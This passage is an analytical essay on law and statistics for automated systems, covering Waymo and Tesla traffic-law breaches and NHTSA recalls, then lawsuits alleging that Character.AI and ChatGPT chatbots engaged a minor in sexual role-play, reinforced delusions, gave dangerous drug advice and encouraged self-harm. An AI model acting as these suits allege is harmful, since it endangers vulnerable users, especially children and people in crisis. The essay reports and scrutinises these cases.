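Most such failures never enter the federal crash data. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) makes this point about a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police databases omit untouched vehicles. If a robotaxi ran a red light and two other drivers hit each other while avoiding it, the robotaxi's injury rate would not change.

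Shared software makes the pattern worse than the totals suggest. A hundred human drivers who ignore a crossing signal probably do so for different reasons, such as impatience, drink or a phone, but the fleet's 300 failures all have the same cause, so they will happen again wherever a signal looks the same. Waymo's parking tickets near Pier 39 show how a fleet's breaches can cluster, and its repeated failures to stop for school buses are a more serious case. The usual confidence intervals assume that events are independent, which is reasonable for crashes involving many drivers but not for a fault that every car shares.

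### Counting breaches per encounter

To measure compliance directly, a company or regulator would divide the number of breaches by the number of times the rule applied:

breach rate = breaches ÷ encounters

For the railway crossings, this gives a breach rate of 3% for the fleet and 1% for human drivers, however many miles either group drives elsewhere. California's notices of noncompliance could supply part of the breach count, but nobody has to report how often the rule applied.

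If both numbers come from the cars' own logs, they may leave out the worst failures, because a car that fails to recognise a flashing signal may not record that it met one. An auditor would need another record of when the rule applied, such as the railway's log of when each signal was flashing. People could also watch a random sample of the cars' video. Cameras at the same crossings could show how often human drivers stop, which police crash reports can't.

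The rule of three also applies to encounters. A fleet that stops at 300 flashing crossings without a failure has shown that its breach rate is below 1%, and 10,000 stops without a failure would put it below 0.03%. The encounters must be varied, because 10,000 stops at one crossing mainly show that the software can recognise that crossing. Each new version of the software also needs a fresh count, at least for the rules its changes might affect.

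Testers can create rare encounters instead of waiting for them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had only six of the fourteen driving competencies they looked for, and it crashed about a thousand times as often as an average human driver. Results for each competency show which abilities are missing, which a crash rate can't do. But a developer may prepare its software for a known test, so regulators would still need crash counts from public roads.

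Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its driverless miles by month and location. For a few important rules, such as those on red lights and railway crossings, a regulator could ask companies to include in the same report how often each rule applied and how often their vehicles broke it, listed by software version.

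## How US regulators treated law-breaking by vehicles with good records

Regulators can act on one kind of violation without waiting for better data. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has questioned Tesla and Waymo about software that broke traffic laws, in cases where neither company knew of a collision. Both companies recalled the software, though Waymo pointed out how few people its cars injure.

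### The federal test for a recall

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer must act if its vehicles have a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury when accidents happen. If the manufacturer does nothing, NHTSA can order a recall and go to court to enforce it. NHTSA (2016) explained in an enforcement bulletin how it applies this test and confirmed that the test covers self-driving software.

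A vehicle has a defect if it is subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation. "Significant" only means more than trivial, so the failures can be a small share of the total. The agency considers how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, how important the part is to safe driving and how badly a failure could hurt someone. It doesn't have to count failures if engineers already know the cause. A known software fault is a defect even if it has never appeared on the road.

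In the second part of the test, the agency asks whether the defect is likely to lead to more than a negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths. If the danger is serious enough, a very small number is sufficient.

NHTSA applies the test to one fault at a time because the Act defines a defect as something wrong with a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. If a car's brake lines leak, its maker must recall it even if it has the best crash-test results on the market. The car's crash protection doesn't make the brakes any safer, and owners keep that protection after the repair.

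Waymo's 2026 recalls follow this pattern. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company announced two more recalls in November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

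The company in the running example would probably have to recall its software too. Six people injured at red lights is more than a trivial number, and the $150 check shows that a repair exists. The forty people the fleet spared would not affect whether a recall was required. The company's best argument would be that, as the bulletin acknowledges, manufacturers don't have to build vehicles that "never fail". That argument might protect software that misses one red light in a million at random, but not software that keeps missing the same kind of signal.

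A traffic violation matters to NHTSA because it may show that a car is likely to hit someone. The agency doesn't enforce state traffic laws, and the federal test for a defect doesn't mention them, so breaking one is not automatically a federal defect.

### Cadillacs with few injuries

The pitman arm, which carries the driver's steering to the front wheels, could snap on 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. General Motors tried to avoid a recall notice by showing that the defect had hurt almost nobody. In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), usually called the *Pitman Arms* case, the D.C. Circuit decided whether the company had to warn the owners.

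By the time of the trial, the Cadillacs had covered about 24 billion miles, nearly ninety times as far as Waymo's driverless fleet had by June 2026. There was no documented death or injury from a broken arm. An expert for General Motors predicted that over the remaining cars' lifetimes, the defect would cause one incapacitating injury and one less serious injury, with less than a 1% chance of a death. He argued that the arms broke only during parking and other slow manoeuvres. The trial judge accepted that this was not an unreasonable risk.

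The appeals court reversed the decision in a very short opinion. The company had sold six times as many replacement arms for these Cadillacs as for the models before and after them. Arms had broken while people were driving, and drivers lose control of the car when this part breaks. The court held that these undisputed facts were enough to show an unreasonable risk of accidents, and it didn't discuss the injury forecast.

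Judge Leventhal, who dissented in part, described most of the evidence. He agreed that General Motors should not have won, but he wanted a new trial where it could try to prove that the failures were harmless. He distinguished the occasional "lemon", which is part of the ordinary risk of driving, from a systematic defect in a whole class of cars. He considered a systematic defect in a vital part unreasonable unless the manufacturer could prove otherwise. NHTSA's bulletin quotes this passage as though it came from the court, although the majority was harder on General Motors than he was.

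Leventhal also thought the company's statistics were poor. The forecast relied on 64 confirmed failures, two of which had led to minor accidents, but sales of replacement arms suggested thousands of failures. General Motors had mostly waited for customers to complain. One driver, Karen Arbuckle, testified that her steering failed in a turn and her Cadillac crossed to the opposite kerb. The oncoming lane happened to be empty, so she would not have appeared in a count of injuries.

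The same court dealt with the injury forecast directly later that year. Some Chevrolets and Buicks from the mid-1960s had carburettors with a badly fitted plug, which could come loose and spill petrol onto the engine. At least 665 fires had been reported. General Motors predicted between zero and three future injuries and called that number "exceedingly small". Wright (1977), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, assumed that the forecast was correct and still ruled against the company. He wrote that even an exceedingly small number was "unreasonably large" for a defect this dangerous, and that drivers who had escaped burning cars through luck and quick reactions might not be lucky next time. He also read *Pitman Arms* as rejecting the same sort of forecast.

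Few injuries therefore do not excuse a dangerous defect. General Motors never argued that its cars were safer overall than other cars, so neither case directly resolves the robotaxi company's argument. But the robotaxi company's 80% figure is less relevant than General Motors' evidence, because the Cadillac forecast at least covered injuries from the broken part.

The two decisions have a limited reach. An engine fire and a loss of steering are obvious emergencies, whereas a robotaxi that goes through a stop sign can still steer and brake. The court also considered cost. Wright noted that he was only requiring General Motors to notify owners about a part it had fitted badly, not to build perfect cars at any price. Software updates are usually cheap to send out, so a robotaxi company could rarely cite cost in its defense once its engineers had found a repair.

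General Motors succeeded only on the penalty in the carburettor case. The trial judge had fined it the maximum of $400,000 for not sending the notices, and Wright sent the fine back to the trial court so that the company could argue for a lower one. A manufacturer's good faith can reduce the penalty even when it does not excuse the defect.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's 2022 recall concerned software designed to break a traffic law. The company had given some owners a test version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. If an owner switched on its "rolling stop" function, the car could roll through an all-way stop, where the law requires every driver to halt.

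Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the form on which a manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a defect, lists the conditions required for the car to go through a junction without stopping fully. The car had to be going slower than 5.6 mph with a good view of the junction, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby.

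Tesla's engineers had replaced a fixed rule with their own judgment about when stopping was worthwhile, as many human drivers do. The stop-sign laws make no exception for a slow roll through an empty junction, even though it may well be harmless.

Tesla introduced the function in October 2020. NHTSA raised questions about it and met with Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable the function with a software update. It knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that there were "no safety issues" (Claims Journal, 2022). NHTSA replied that federal law forbids selling vehicles with unreasonably dangerous defects, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe". In its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla stated that it had decided that a safety defect existed.

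The lack of crashes is only limited evidence that the rolling stops were safe. Only a few thousand cars had the test software until late September 2021, and the number didn't reach nearly 60,000 until January 2022. The recall report doesn't give the number of rolling stops. If the cars had made 30,000 without a crash, the rule of three would show only that the crash rate was probably below one in 10,000 stops. But neither Tesla nor NHTSA published evidence that the rolling stops had made crashes more likely. The report says only that they "may increase the risk of collision".

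Tesla recalled Full Self-Driving again a year later, this time in all 362,758 cars that had it. The software could go straight from a turn-only lane and did not always obey speed limits, according to Fortune (2023). The earlier recall removed one function that Tesla had included on purpose, but this one dealt with several kinds of lawbreaking that Tesla presumably had not intended.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a broader investigation into traffic violations by Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million Teslas. It had received 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had run red lights, and several of those incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. By December 2025 the agency had counted about 80 alleged violations. It began the investigation as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, which can lead to a deeper engineering analysis and then a recall.

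People had been hurt this time, so NHTSA had more evidence than in the rolling-stop case. Responsibility is harder to assign, because a human driver was supposed to be watching and could have braked. NHTSA can still treat the software as defective. Its bulletin warns that a system may be unreasonably dangerous if its design doesn't account for foreseeable driver inattention.

### Waymo and the school buses

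Waymo's school bus violations are the closest real test of whether a good safety record can excuse breaking a fixed rule, because its cars have no human driver to share the blame and its safety record is far better documented than Tesla's.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident.

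NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, when this was the only incident it had on file. The opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), noted that Waymo's system had driven 100 million miles by July and was adding about two million a week. Partly because of that mileage, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Waymo usually cites its mileage to show how rare its crashes are. NHTSA used the same 100 million miles to infer that the cars had broken the law more often than anyone had noticed. Both uses are reasonable. A fleet that drives that far has many chances to repeat a mistake, so the violation someone filmed was very unlikely to be the only one. The agency was right that there were other incidents, but most of those miles were irrelevant because the fault came from newer software.

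### How the software learned the wrong priority

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to software released on 20 August 2025, which used a new method of predicting what other road users were about to do. Most of the fleet had it by mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. With the new software, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus, and then drive on to clear the way.

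The engineers had intended the cars to stop for a school bus and to make room for a bus whose driver wants to move. Both actions are correct, but the software applied them in the wrong order. An injury rate could not have revealed the problem, because none of the cars hit anyone.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in these incidents. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. A manufacturer would need much longer to repair thousands of privately owned cars in garages.

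By 20 November, the Austin Independent School District, whose buses have cameras that record passing cars, had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, according to a district letter quoted in Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the car drove on just after a student had crossed in front of it and "while the student was still in the road". School Bus Fleet reports that five of the violations came after Waymo had written to reassure the district on 5 November. Those five don't prove that the repair failed, because Waymo was still installing it for most of that time.

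The district asked Waymo to stop driving near its schools while buses were picking up and dropping off students. Waymo refused. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the company had received its twentieth citation by 1 December, which the district said came after the repair. Atlanta's public schools knew of six more violations.

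A pause would have applied only in one district, for a few hours on school days. Human drivers, who crash more often by Waymo's figures, would have replaced some of the trips. But the company could have limited any extra crashes by avoiding only the streets where buses were stopping.

In an email of 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office also asked whether Waymo had paused or planned to pause driving at those times, and whether it would file a recall for its software repair (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December Waymo's safety board reviewed the problem, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. The company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, more than three weeks after it had finished repairing them.

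The recall therefore changed nothing in the cars, but it put on record that Waymo considered the behaviour a safety defect, and it committed the company to a particular remedy that the agency could later check. The board had looked at the human figures before the decision and, whatever they showed, Waymo did not treat them as a reason to avoid a recall.

### Breaches after the repair

The cars kept passing school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements but can't order a recall, began its own inquiry. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) contains preliminary findings about one violation.

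Just before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car stopped correctly, and its software prompted a remote assistant (a person who advises the cars) to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

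The November repair could not have prevented this, because a person gave the wrong answer and the software relied on it. A company that promises to obey a rule has to check its staff and procedures as well as its code. NHTSA had allowed for this in December by defining the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to driving.

Waymo's recall report links 12 citations to the software fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, whereas Austin and Atlanta had recorded 26 violations by early December. The counts may differ because some violations had other causes or didn't lead to a citation. Repairing that one fault was unlikely to eliminate all the violations.

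On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents the agency had found happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

A higher count after the repair doesn't necessarily mean the cars got worse, because the faulty software had been in general use for only about two months before the repair and the period after it was much longer. If there were ten incidents in the first two months and fifteen in the next six, for example, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had halved. The agency has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates.

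Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has had no citations since March. It also notes that a recall query is not a finding that the repair failed. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car.

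Local tickets put little pressure on Waymo. A citation in Austin reportedly costs $300, so twenty come to $6,000. Federal penalties for withholding information are much larger. When the agency sent Waymo detailed questions in December 2025, it warned that failing to answer could lead to penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

### Waymo's two statistical answers

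Waymo responded to the investigation by comparing its cars with human drivers. When CBS News asked about the school buses, a spokesperson said that the cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers and a twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company also said its cars had performed better than human drivers around school buses since the November update.

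The pedestrian figure concerns the kind of people school-bus laws protect, but it covers all of the cars' driving, so it is very weak evidence of whether the cars stop for school buses.

The school bus comparison is much more relevant, because it measures Waymo's cars against human drivers facing the same rule in the same situation. It is also harder to check, because it requires breach rates per encounter for both.

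In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked whether the company believed that its approach complied with every applicable school bus law. A low breach rate would not answer the second question.

Waymo also made an argument in its recall report that doesn't depend on averages. It said the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars drove past the buses. These sensors are rather like the street lamp in *Martin v. Herzog*, which might have made up for the missing lights on the buggy. Waymo's argument is a better kind of answer than the fleet's record because it concerns the same car at the same bus. But a bus can hide a child from the car's sensors until she steps out from in front of it, and a stopped car doesn't need to react in time.

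A similar issue arose in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near another school, an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened a separate investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given that it was drop-off time and children were nearby. Waymo argued that its car had hit the child at a much lower speed than an attentive human driver would have, and called this "a demonstration of the material safety benefit" of its system, in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026). This comparison is better than a fleet average because it considers a human driver in the same situation. However, it starts from the moment the child appeared, and NHTSA is also investigating whether the car should have been driving more slowly before then.

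### How often people pass school buses

Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. In a 2022 survey by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, nearly 80,000 school bus drivers counted about 51,600 illegal passes in one day, or 0.65 per bus driver. The association estimated more than 41 million illegal passes a year nationwide.

The NTSB's account of the January morning in Austin shows the same thing on a small scale. Waymo's car was the first to stop for the bus. Before the remote assistant replied, three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it and a fourth passed in the other direction. A fifth car, which was behind the Waymo, followed it past the bus. Five of the six vehicles that broke the law had human drivers, none of whom had been told that the bus's signals were off. But the investigators chose this stop because a Waymo had broken the law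 there, so it can't show how often Waymos or human drivers break that law. The driver behind the Waymo might also have stayed stopped if the Waymo had.

The national survey can't be compared directly with Waymo's record either, because it counts violations per bus, not per encounter. A bus makes many stops, and several cars may have to wait at each one. Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, they would have had about 45,000 in the fifteen weeks of the school year before 1 December. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 26 violations by then. The table shows how much the comparison depends on assumptions like this.

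| | Assumed encounters | Illegal passes | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, light traffic | 120 per bus per day | 0.65 | 0.54% |
| Human drivers, heavy traffic | 400 per bus per day | 0.65 | 0.16% |
| Waymo, all cities | 45,000 | 26 | 0.06% |
| Waymo, Austin only | 4,500 | 20 | 0.44% |

The all-cities figure understates the violation rate of Waymo's cars, because it includes encounters in every city but violations from only two school districts. By that figure, the cars did much better than human drivers even with the faulty software. If a tenth of the encounters were in Austin, the cars there did slightly better than human drivers in light traffic and almost three times as badly as human drivers in heavy traffic. Waymo's claim that its cars have done better than human drivers since the repair is therefore plausible, but these numbers aren't enough to confirm it.

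Austin's school district could compare human drivers with Waymo cars more fairly than any national survey could. The cameras on its buses record everyone who passes, so the district could count how many human drivers and Waymo cars met the same buses at the same stops, and what share of each failed to stop. It would also have to review video of the vehicles that stopped, which would never lead to a ticket.

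The district's police say, based on the camera programme, that 98% of drivers who receive one citation never receive a second, whereas Waymo kept getting them. This comparison is unfair to Waymo as a measure of how dangerous its cars are, because it counts the whole Austin fleet as one offender, although the fleet meets far more school buses than any single motorist does. It has some merit as a measure of how well each responds to correction, since one ticket seems to be enough for most people, and Waymo had a team of engineers, its own recordings and the ability to change every car at once.

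How often human drivers illegally pass school buses might also matter under the federal test. NHTSA's bulletin says that, where appropriate, whether a defect exists may depend on how often similar vehicles fail. Waymo could argue that the similar vehicles are ordinary cars, which often pass school buses. The agency could answer that when a driver ignores a stop arm, the driver is at fault and the car hasn't failed. In a robotaxi, however, driving is part of the vehicle's performance, so the better comparison might be with other companies' driverless cars, or with Waymo's own software before August 2025, which did not have this fault.

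Even if human drivers were the right comparison, being better than them might not be enough. An illegal pass can kill a child, and under the bulletin, a danger's rarity counts for less when the harm would be severe. The recall query, still open in early December 2026, could show how the agency applies this to a repair that greatly reduces violations but doesn't end them.

### What a recall proves in a damages suit

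Tesla filed its stop-sign recall and Waymo its school bus recall after NHTSA asked questions, but before the agency had formally decided that the software was defective. No judge has considered whether breaking a traffic law without a crash is an unreasonable risk under the Act. Both companies also had practical reasons not to fight, since the repairs were cheap and a public argument in favour of driving past school buses would have been hard to win.

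The federal test for a recall is whether a vehicle is likely to hurt people in future, not whether its maker took reasonable care, so a recall is not a finding of negligence. A company can test its software thoroughly, discover an unforeseeable fault and still have to recall it.

Suppose a Waymo car had injured a student while passing a school bus in Austin on 10 November 2025. The student's lawyer would probably begin with the Texas school bus law, which protects students in that position, and would not need the recall to show a breach. But the dates in the recall report would help show that Waymo's engineers had identified the fault in October and that the company kept the cars running while it installed the repair. Waymo would point out that it had acted within days. A jury could then consider whether Waymo should have kept its cars away from school buses until every car had the new software.

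The case would be different if the injury had happened on 22 September, the date of the first incident Waymo traced to the fault, because the company did not yet know about the fault. In an ordinary negligence claim, the student would then have to show that reasonable testing of the August software would have caught it. A simulated school bus stop is an obvious test for a car that drives near schools, but the recall report doesn't list the tests Waymo ran before the release.

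A recall like this one would help the pedestrian in the running example much less. It would show that the company's software had once misjudged school buses, but not that it had a fault at red lights, so a judge who required substantial similarity would probably exclude it. NHTSA's practice of treating each fault separately helps her when the company cites its whole fleet's record, but it also prevents her from using recalls for other faults as proof of the one that broke her leg.

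## Lawsuits over chatbots and AI agents

No US agency can order a chatbot recall the way NHTSA can order a car recall, so disputes over chatbots and safety laws have mostly gone to court. Those laws are harder to apply than a red-light rule because legislatures wrote most of them with people in mind, and they often depend on what a person knew or intended.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III killed himself moments after exchanging messages with a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. He had used the app for ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, as well as its two founders and Google.

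One of Garcia's claims was negligence per se, based on section 847.0135(5)(a) of the Florida Statutes. That law makes it a crime for a person to intentionally simulate sexual activity live over an internet service if the person knows or should know that a child under 16 is viewing it. She said the chatbots had done this in several conversations with her son.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants argued that Garcia had not described any simulated sexual activity. On 21 May, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that both sides had offered only "conclusory statements" about whether the messages counted as such activity. She concluded that Garcia had stated a claim and let it go ahead.

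On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim, so the ruling did not find that Character Technologies had broken the law. Conway did not discuss whose intention counts when software writes the messages, or whether a law against sexual exploitation is meant to prevent suicide. Under *Gorris*, the second question would be a serious obstacle for Garcia. She could have answered that despair and self-harm are among the reasons for protecting children from exploitation.

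If she had proved a violation, Florida law would probably have treated it more strictly than running a red light. The Supreme Court of Florida held in *deJesus v. Seaboard Coast Line Railroad* (1973) that breaking a statute is negligence per se if the statute protects a particular class of people from a particular kind of injury. Breaking an ordinary traffic law in Florida is only evidence of negligence. Even a long record of refusing sexual role-play with other children would not have excused the chatbots' messages to this one.

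Conway also held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech, which the First Amendment might protect.

Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the case in January 2026, before trial, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also settled similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had suggested that early wins like Garcia's might give claimants false hope. The settlement leaves both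 that question and the negligence per se claim unresolved.

### Practising medicine without a licence

Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, attempted suicide in March 2025. He alleges in *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a Tech Justice Law complaint dated 1 July 2026, that ChatGPT spent weeks confirming his belief that he was Jesus Christ and then encouraged the attempt.

His fifth claim is negligence, based on two sections of California's Business and Professions Code. Section 2052 forbids practising medicine without a licence. Section 4999.9 forbids developers from letting an AI system imply that its advice comes from a licensed person. Lines argues that violating either section creates a presumption of negligence under section 669 of the Evidence Code.

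A missing licence does not show that the treatment was bad, which weakens the licensing claim and defeated a similar argument in *Brown v. Shyne*. Lines's main example is that ChatGPT called his nerve pain a "good sign" and advised him about his medication for it, which has little obvious connection with a suicide attempt during a manic episode. He would have a stronger argument if he relied on ChatGPT's responses to his mania, which a competent doctor would probably have recognised. But a jury could find those responses careless without any licensing law.

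Section 4999.9 fits the doctrine better because it targets the danger that people will trust a machine as they would a doctor. Garcia described that danger when she complained of characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist". But discussing nerve pain does not necessarily imply that a general chatbot has a licence. Section 4999.9 also took effect in January 2026, nine months after Lines was hurt, so OpenAI could hardly have broken it in March 2025.

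Seven weeks before Lines's complaint, the same lawyers sued OpenAI on behalf of the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the family alleges that ChatGPT recommended a combination of drugs to him on the day of the overdose. They also rely on the medical licensing rules, which fit this case much more closely because they are meant to prevent dangerous drug advice. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. Withdrawing a version protects later users but, like a recall, does not settle who pays for an earlier injury.

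### Florida and eight other states

State governments have mostly relied on consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. One count in the complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026), is based on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires a parent's consent before an online service knowingly collects personal information from a child under 13. Florida brings this count under a state law rather than the federal act. The state law treats a breach of any rule against unfair practices as an unfair practice, which works much like negligence per se. In a separate negligence count, Florida alleges only a lack of ordinary care.

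The penalty is up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Florida wouldn't have to prove that OpenAI actually knew it was acting unfairly, because a violation also counts as willful if the company ought to have realised this. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. The fact that nearly all of ChatGPT's users are older would not change that total.

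A good overall record is more likely to help under the ordinary test of unfairness, which Florida also invokes. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. OpenAI could cite everything people gain from ChatGPT. But Florida is objecting to a particular practice, so only the benefits of collecting children's data without asking their parents should count. As with the $150 check in the robotaxi example, users would keep the other benefits if the company fixed the problem.

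In September 2026, a federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law. Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

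On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately under their own consumer protection laws. They allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm. The states want court orders, civil penalties and damages, and some also want limits on self-improving models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

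OpenAI answered that "no system can be perfect" and that it had built age-specific protections many competitors lack (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

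Those figures are weak evidence about the teenagers the states are worried about. If 99 teenagers spend ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and one spends eight hours, the average is 14.7 minutes. A teenager who uses it for homework may also confide in it at night.

The overall record is more relevant to the states' claims of deception. If OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT is safe, the chatbot's failure rate is direct evidence of whether the claim is true. A low rate would help the company unless it had promised something more specific, for example that the version for teenagers never discusses methods of self-harm.

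OpenAI's reported defences in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University don't depend on how rarely ChatGPT goes wrong. The company argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has replied that the company can't rely on the First Amendment either.

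### Twelve thousand failures a week

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If 99.999% of them have no trouble with its chatbots each week, there are still 12,000 failures a week, or 624,000 a year.

At that scale, a developer can't plausibly say it never expected a particular kind of failure. It also has to take more expensive precautions. Suppose one failure in 10,000 leads to a serious injury and each injury does $4 million of harm. There would then be about 62 injuries a year, and a filter that prevented half of them would prevent about $125 million of harm a year. Under the Hand formula, the developer would have to install the filter if it cost less than that, counting both the engineering and the nuisance to people whose harmless questions it blocked.

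The true failure rate is unknown outside the companies. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, according to JURIST. The estimate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT fails in those conversations. The same share of 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million people a week.

At the same time, OpenAI published results from testing its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader compared the answers with the company's own description of good behaviour. The new version of GPT-5 met that description 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge answers often disagreed about what counted as a failure, agreeing with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

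Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported in December 2025 that its Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that suggested a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer test conversations the figure was 86%. Garcia and Lines both allege harm that built up over weeks or months, so the longer tests are closer to those cases.

Nobody can turn these scores into a real-world failure rate, because the developers deliberately chose hard cases. If ChatGPT failed 9% of the 1.8 million people, the newer GPT-5's failure rate in the test, it would fail 162,000 a week. At one in 1,000, it would fail 1,800. To show with 95% confidence that the rate across all users was below one in 100,000 a week, reviewers would have to read a week's conversations from about 300,000 randomly chosen users and find no failures. That would be slow, and most users would probably object.

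### What would a person have said?

Even a reliable failure rate for a chatbot would have no obvious baseline for comparison. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because the police record crashes and governments estimate miles driven. But nobody records how often a friend, a teacher or a stranger on a forum says the wrong thing to someone who is suicidal.

It is also unclear which human to compare a chatbot with. A trained counsellor would set a high standard and a teenager's classmate a low one. Many users would otherwise have talked to nobody. No person is available to talk all night for months, as a chatbot is, and Garcia objected partly to this availability.

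Counting deaths among ChatGPT's users doesn't show whether the chatbot is harmful. About nine people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's weekly users died at that rate, about 108,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or 2,000 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have talked to it shortly before they died. A rate above the average might mean that ChatGPT was harmful, or that unhappy people were more likely to confide in it.

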